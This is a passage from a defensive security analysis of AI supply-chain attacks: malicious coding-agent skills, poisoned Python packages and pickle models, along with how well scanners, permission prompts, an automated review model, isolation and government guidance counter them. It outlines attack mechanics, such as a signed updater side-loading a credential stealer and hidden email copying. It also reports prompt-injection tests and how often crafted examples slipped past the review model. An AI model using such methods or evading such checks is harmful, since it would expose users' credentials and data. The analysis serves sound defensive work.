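Koc and colleagues think the scanners specialize, citing the fact that VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub rated malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 7%. That comparison is misleading because SkillSpector had no result for 192 of these 206 skills. It flagged the other 14.

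Xiong and Zhang compared scanners with human judgment, because disagreement between scanners isn't enough to tell which one is right. Two reviewers examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and decided which deserved a closer look.

| Scanner | Skills needing review that it flagged | Its flags that the reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 75% |
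| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

The reviewers would have flagged about a quarter of the weighted cases that all three passed as clean. The reviewers also flagged skills that raised privacy or financial concerns, so these are not detection rates for malware. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files had not changed since March, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry.

Snyk reports much better results for its own scanner, whose main detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of 100 popular skills. However, Snyk had found those malicious skills by reviewing what the scanner flagged, so the scanner was bound to do well on them.

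Scanners were still missing malware in late 2026. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign that had been running since July. The attacker published "improved" versions of popular skills for coding agents, along with a genuine updater for the text editor Notepad++. The updater had a valid signature, but the signature did not cover other files in the same folder. When the skill started the updater, the updater loaded a malicious file from that folder, which installed a credential stealer.

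On November 26, AIR Security counted 487 public repositories that still contained the malware. Of these, 413 were forks (copies made on GitHub), and 20 were real developers' repositories that the attacker had altered with a stolen token. One of the malicious skills was still on skills.sh, another directory of skills, where three security audits had marked it "PASS".

Users can't rely on one another's reviews to identify malicious skills. In June, 78% of the skills on ClawHub had neither a star nor a comment, and it had grown to 68,096 skills by mid-July. Download counts are also unreliable because attackers have inflated them.

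### Signed publishers

Publishers could sign skills the same way they can sign models. Signing was still a proposal on ClawHub at the end of May 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works there. Nearly every skill already names an owner, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that no marketplace ties that name to a verified identity, so it is little evidence of who published the skill.

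Verified identities would make it harder to publish hundreds of malicious skills from disposable accounts. They would also have shown that `postmark-mcp` did not come from Postmark. But they would not have revealed that its developer, who apparently used a real name, would later betray the package's users. A signature would not have protected Amazon Q users either, because Amazon itself released the altered extension.

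### Permission prompts

Many agents ask the user before they run a command or change a file. A user who reads the request can stop a malicious instruction even after installing a bad skill. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, up from the 93% in its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently look harder at those.

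In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work with Claude Code and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Even developers who were several times as careful would still miss many dangerous commands.

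A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off. ClawHub victims who pasted the command into the Terminal themselves would also have bypassed any prompt from the agent.

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for individual and team plans. A second model reviews risky actions and blocks those that seem destructive or that the user did not ask for. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Apollo Research then tested it with examples designed to get past it. The check missed 12% of these at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

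Another company, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in the material that agents read while working. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the check turned on. The check can have contributed only a little to this result, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time without it.

These results may not carry over to malicious skills. A user who installs a skill has chosen to have the agent follow its instructions, so a reviewing model may find it harder to tell which steps the user wanted. The model also reviews the agent's call to a tool, but `postmark-mcp` added the extra address after that call.

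### Isolation

A user can also run the agent in a container or another closed environment that gives it access only to chosen files and websites. This limits the damage even when nobody recognizes the attack. A credential stealer could take much less from a container with no browser passwords or wallets. The ClawHub studies did not measure how many attacks isolation would stop.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolation safe but "high-maintenance", because the user has to configure each new ability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer weakens the isolation. This is a serious drawback for skills, since 57% of those in Xiong and Zhang's study showed signs of using the network. A user who keeps allowing exceptions may end up with little isolation.

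A tool also needs access to whatever it works with. `postmark-mcp` had to handle its users' email, and restricting it to Postmark's servers would not have stopped the theft, because the hidden copies went out through Postmark with the rest of the mail. A similar restriction would have stopped `rankaj` from sending out the stolen keys, since a weather skill has no reason to contact the site that received them.

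## Which precautions would have stopped which attack

For these two techniques, ATLAS mostly recommends precautions that keep malicious code off a machine, and several of the attacks would have got past them. Fewer of its recommendations reduce the harm the code does once it runs.

### What ATLAS recommends

The July 2026 data file from MITRE contains 37 mitigations and links each one to the techniques it counters. Seven bear directly on unsafe code in packages and models:

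- **Verify AI artifacts:** compare each file's checksum with the published one.
- **Code signing:** refuse software and models that lack a valid signature.
- **AI bill of materials:** keep a list of everything that went into an AI system.
- **Vulnerability scanning:** look for unsafe calls in model files and known flaws in dependencies. MITRE adds that scanners should cope with damaged model files, which the nullifAI attacker used.
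- **Restrict library loading:** stop programs from loading code from unapproved places.
- **User training:** teach developers to recognize malicious artifacts.
- **AI red team:** have authorized testers bring a harmless but untrusted package, model or agent tool in through the company's usual channels, and see whether anything stops it. MITRE added this one on July 21, 2026.

Other linked mitigations, such as cleaning training data and testing a model for hidden triggers, mainly concern how a model behaves.

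LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the infected container images in October, so MITRE's claim that enforcing code signing "can prevent the compromise of the AI supply chain" is too strong. Checksums have the same weakness. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies in several other countries, points out that a checksum can't reveal changes made before publication. User training probably helps a little, but only 14% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a clearly dangerous command.

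The list also has gaps. None of its 37 mitigations is a cooldown. Sandboxing is in the file, but MITRE links it to the misuse of agents' tools, not to AML.T0010 or AML.T0011. A company that looked up only those two entries would find isolation mentioned in passing, as something for a red team to test. MITRE links no mitigation directly to poisoned agent tools (AML.T0011.002), although the general advice for User Execution (AML.T0011) presumably applies to them.

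### What a bill of materials is for

A software bill of materials lists the packages in a program. An AI bill of materials adds the models, datasets and other resources that went into an AI system. For the document assistant that the developer was building at the start, a useful one would record:

- every package, including indirect dependencies, with its exact version and hash
- the model's repository, commit and file hashes
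- the source of any data used to adapt the model, and any changes to that data
- the agent tools and skills connected to it, with their versions.

Suppose a company hears on March 24 that LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 are malicious. If it has a current list of the software on each system, it can search for those versions in minutes. Otherwise its staff have to examine every server and laptop, and many staff won't know they have LiteLLM, because another package installed it. Speed matters because the company can't replace the stolen keys until it knows which machines held them. In October, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials within about four and a half hours.

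A bill of materials records what a build contains but doesn't block anything, so if a build had picked up version 1.82.8, the list would have included it. It can also miss machines. A temporary build server may install a bad version and be shut down before anyone makes a list, and the tools on a developer's laptop may not be on any list. Installation logs can fill some of these gaps.

Tools can list packages automatically. Models and data take more work, because someone has to record where they came from and keep the record current. A company that searches an outdated list and finds nothing may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

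Once a company has found the affected machines, it has to check what the malware left behind. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* gives a command to search for start-up hooks in `.pth` files. However, the command starts Python to find the right folder, so on an infected machine it would run the hook it is meant to find. It also doesn't look for `sitecustomize.py`, the other start-up file in the October attack. Searching a copy of the disk on a clean machine is safer.

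### Limiting what the code can do

Developers can avoid much of the harm from an unfamiliar model by loading it where there is nothing to steal:

1. Download the files without opening them.
2. Copy them into a container or virtual machine that has no network connection, personal files or tokens.
3. Load and test the model there.
4. To keep the model, convert its weights to safetensors and move only the new weight file out.

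NCSC-NZ similarly recommends that organizations first test outside data on dedicated isolated systems. MITRE advises building the container from a clean image before each run, so that nothing carries over from the previous run.

A test that finds nothing suspicious does not show that the original file is safe, because some malicious models act only after loading. A developer who keeps using the pickle file must therefore keep running it in isolation. This is inconvenient because the developer must download everything in advance, give the container access to the graphics processor, and find another way to debug a program that needs the internet. An agent whose job is to search the web can't work without internet access.

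Short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials, such as PyPI's 15-minute upload tokens, are less useful to an attacker if malware steals them. LiteLLM did the opposite when it gave its AI agents the owner's token. The main drawback is setup time. Somebody has to work out which permissions each job needs, jobs fail if they are given too few, and a training run that lasts for days needs a way to renew its credentials. Malware on a running machine can still use a token before it expires, as in the mistralai attack.

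Projects that publish software can also keep their publishing keys away from other people's code. One job installs the third-party tools, runs the tests and builds the package, but has no key. A second job has the key and only uploads the finished file. LiteLLM's pipeline lacked this separation in March.

Building a package in one job and uploading it in another protects the publishing key, but malicious code in the first job can still alter the file that the second job uploads, as the tampered cache did at Ultralytics. Builds also become slower and harder to maintain because the jobs can't share an environment.

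### Twelve cases and seven precautions

The table takes the point of view of a user who had set up one precaution before the attack and applied it properly:

- **Pinning** means a lock file with hashes that predates the attack or, for a model, a fixed commit.
- **Cooldown** means a three-day wait enforced by a package installer, so it doesn't cover model hubs or skill registries.
- **Attestation check** means refusing any file that the expected publisher's pipeline or key did not sign.
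- **Model scan** means a scan of the weight files for unsafe calls.
- **Safe format** means accepting weights only as safetensors.
- **Isolation** means a container that holds only the program's own files and keys and can connect only to approved addresses.
- **Scoped credentials** means that the user's machine holds only short-lived tokens with few permissions.

"Stopped" means the precaution would have prevented the main harm, even if some malicious code had run. "Limited" means it would have protected some users or reduced the loss. Some of these tools did not exist when the earlier attacks happened.

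| Case | Pinning | Cooldown | Attestation check | Model scan | Safe format | Isolation | Scoped credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | Stopped | Limited | Stopped | No effect | No effect | Limited | Limited |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, 2024 | Stopped | Stopped | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stopped | No effect |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, 2024 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | No effect | No effect | Stopped | Limited |
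| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | No effect | No effect | Limited | Limited |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October 2026 | Stopped | Stopped | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stopped | Limited |
| Agent Framework, November 2026 | Stopped | Stopped | Unclear | No effect | No effect | Limited | Limited |
| Malware under an invented package name (no confirmed victim) | No effect | Limited | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limited | Limited |
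| Pickle models that open a reverse shell | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limited | Stopped | Stopped | Limited |
| Fake Qwen2 models with mining scripts, 2026 | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stopped | No effect |
| Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter, 2026 | No effect | No effect | Stopped | No effect | No effect | Stopped | Limited |
| `postmark-mcp`, 2025 | Stopped | Limited | Limited | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
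| Fake prerequisites on ClawHub, 2026 | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limited | Limited |

The attestation cell for Agent Framework is unclear because it depends on whether the attacker used Microsoft's pipeline or uploaded the files directly.

Pinning would have stopped seven of the twelve attacks. In all seven, the attacker replaced something the victim already used. Pinning does not protect a victim who chooses a malicious file from the start. For example, if a developer accepts an invented package name and then makes a lock file, the lock file pins the attacker's package.

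A three-day cooldown would not have protected everyone from torchtriton. The fake package was on PyPI from December 25 to December 30, so someone who installed a nightly build on December 29 would still have got it. A week's cooldown would have blocked it until it was removed. Amazon's altered coding extension also went unnoticed for six days, so the usual recommendation of a week seems better than PyPI's example of three days, although it delays updates more.

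Both LiteLLM attacks stole keys from gateway servers, but isolation would have worked better against the October one. A gateway needs to reach its database and the AI providers, and little else, so its connections can be limited to a short list of approved addresses. The October malware sent its data to the lookalike domain `litellm.dev`, which would not have been on that list, so the theft would have failed. The March malware also used a lookalike domain, but it could spread through Kubernetes and install itself on machines outside the container, where the list might not apply. Torchtriton would have got some data out of a container despite the list, because it hid the data in domain name lookups, which an approved name server normally passes on.

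An approved list of sites doesn't stop an attacker from sending stolen data through a site on the list. The October attacker already kept the backdoor's server address on GitHub and could have sent the stolen keys there too. `postmark-mcp` sent its hidden copies of emails through the one service it had to reach.

The signature check on the fake Privacy Filter is the most debatable entry in the table. OpenAI's real repository includes a signature, so a user who required OpenAI's signature on every file would have rejected `start.bat` and `loader.py`, even if the attacker had copied the real weights and signature. In practice, the check would have protected fewer people than the table suggests, because the victims believed they were on OpenAI's page, and anyone careful enough to check the signature would probably have noticed the account name first.

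The table covers only users, so its last column understates the value of scoped credentials, which would have helped the projects that attackers broke into much more. Revoking the old PyPI token would have prevented the second pair of malicious Ultralytics releases, and a limited account for LiteLLM's agents would have stopped the October attacker from switching off the approval rules. Users can't make a project take these precautions, which is one reason to put security requirements in contracts with suppliers.

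Of the attacks in the table, model scans and safe formats matter only for the pickle models. The simple precaution against the fake Qwen2 models was to leave `trust_remote_code` off.

### What governments ask for

The US Defense Department's best-known guidance on this subject is a joint international publication. In March, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) revised an earlier publication with agencies from seven other countries, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the Defense Department's National Security Agency (NSA). According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the NSA then posted the document as its own information sheet.

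The guidance is advice, and it leaves organizations to decide which measures to put first. It asks them to:

- require and maintain bills of materials for both software and AI
- keep a registry of model versions that they have tested and approved
- use file formats that can't run code, and safe loading settings
- give software only the permissions it needs
- write security requirements into contracts with suppliers
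- prepare a plan for responding to attacks on their AI supply chain.

Most of the guidance fits the cases well, but it is too optimistic in saying that safe formats and loading settings "rarely have significant downsides". That may be true of new models, but PyTorch's restricted loader rejects some popular pickle models. The guidance also describes a 2024 attack, evidently the one on Ultralytics, in which an AI library installed a cryptocurrency miner. It then recommends checksums and signatures, which would not have caught the first two malicious releases. Reproducible builds, which it also suggests, would have caught them.

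The US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, is binding, but so far mainly on the Defense Department. Its most relevant part, reproduced in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) from AGORA, a public collection of AI laws, requires the department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework must address supply chain risks, tampering and theft, and it covers model weights, source code, training data and the software used to evaluate a system. Its strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems.

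Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department will have to follow the framework only after the department writes it into its procurement rules. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that Congress set no deadline for this and asked only for a progress report by June 16, 2026. The act also requires the department to weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. It does not prescribe pinning, isolation or any other precaution in the table, so its effect on these attacks depends on what the department writes.

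That may take a while. Congress wants the framework to build on existing programs, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks contractors' security. The department has suspended CMMC's second phase, which was due on November 10, 2026, after complaints about the burden on small contractors (Singsit, 2026, *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*). The first phase, in which contractors assess themselves, remains in place. By late October, a task force had outlined changes to the program, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

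Two other sections bind the department directly. Section 1512 requires it to adopt a security policy for AI within 180 days and to report on threats by August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Section 1532 bars it from using or acquiring certain AI systems, including DeepSeek's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Banning particular developers would have done little to stop the attacks in the table, because the attackers either posed as someone else or broke into someone else's project.

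The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to draw up a bill of materials covering at least a product's top-level dependencies. A company that listed only those could miss LiteLLM when it arrived as a dependency of something else. As adopted, the act applies its main duties from December 11, 2027, and exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially. The UK agency's part in the March guidance creates no legal duty.

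### How many follow the advice

The surveys that NCSC-NZ cites measure how many organizations have had data leaks or breaches involving AI, not how many take precautions. Records of what people did are more useful here, such as PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned and the zizmor scan's figure of 22% for Trusted Publishing. But these figures count installs and repositories, so they can't be converted into a share of organizations. One company's build pipeline can install the same package thousands of times a day, so a single pipeline that doesn't pin versions may affect PyPI's estimate more than hundreds of developers who do.
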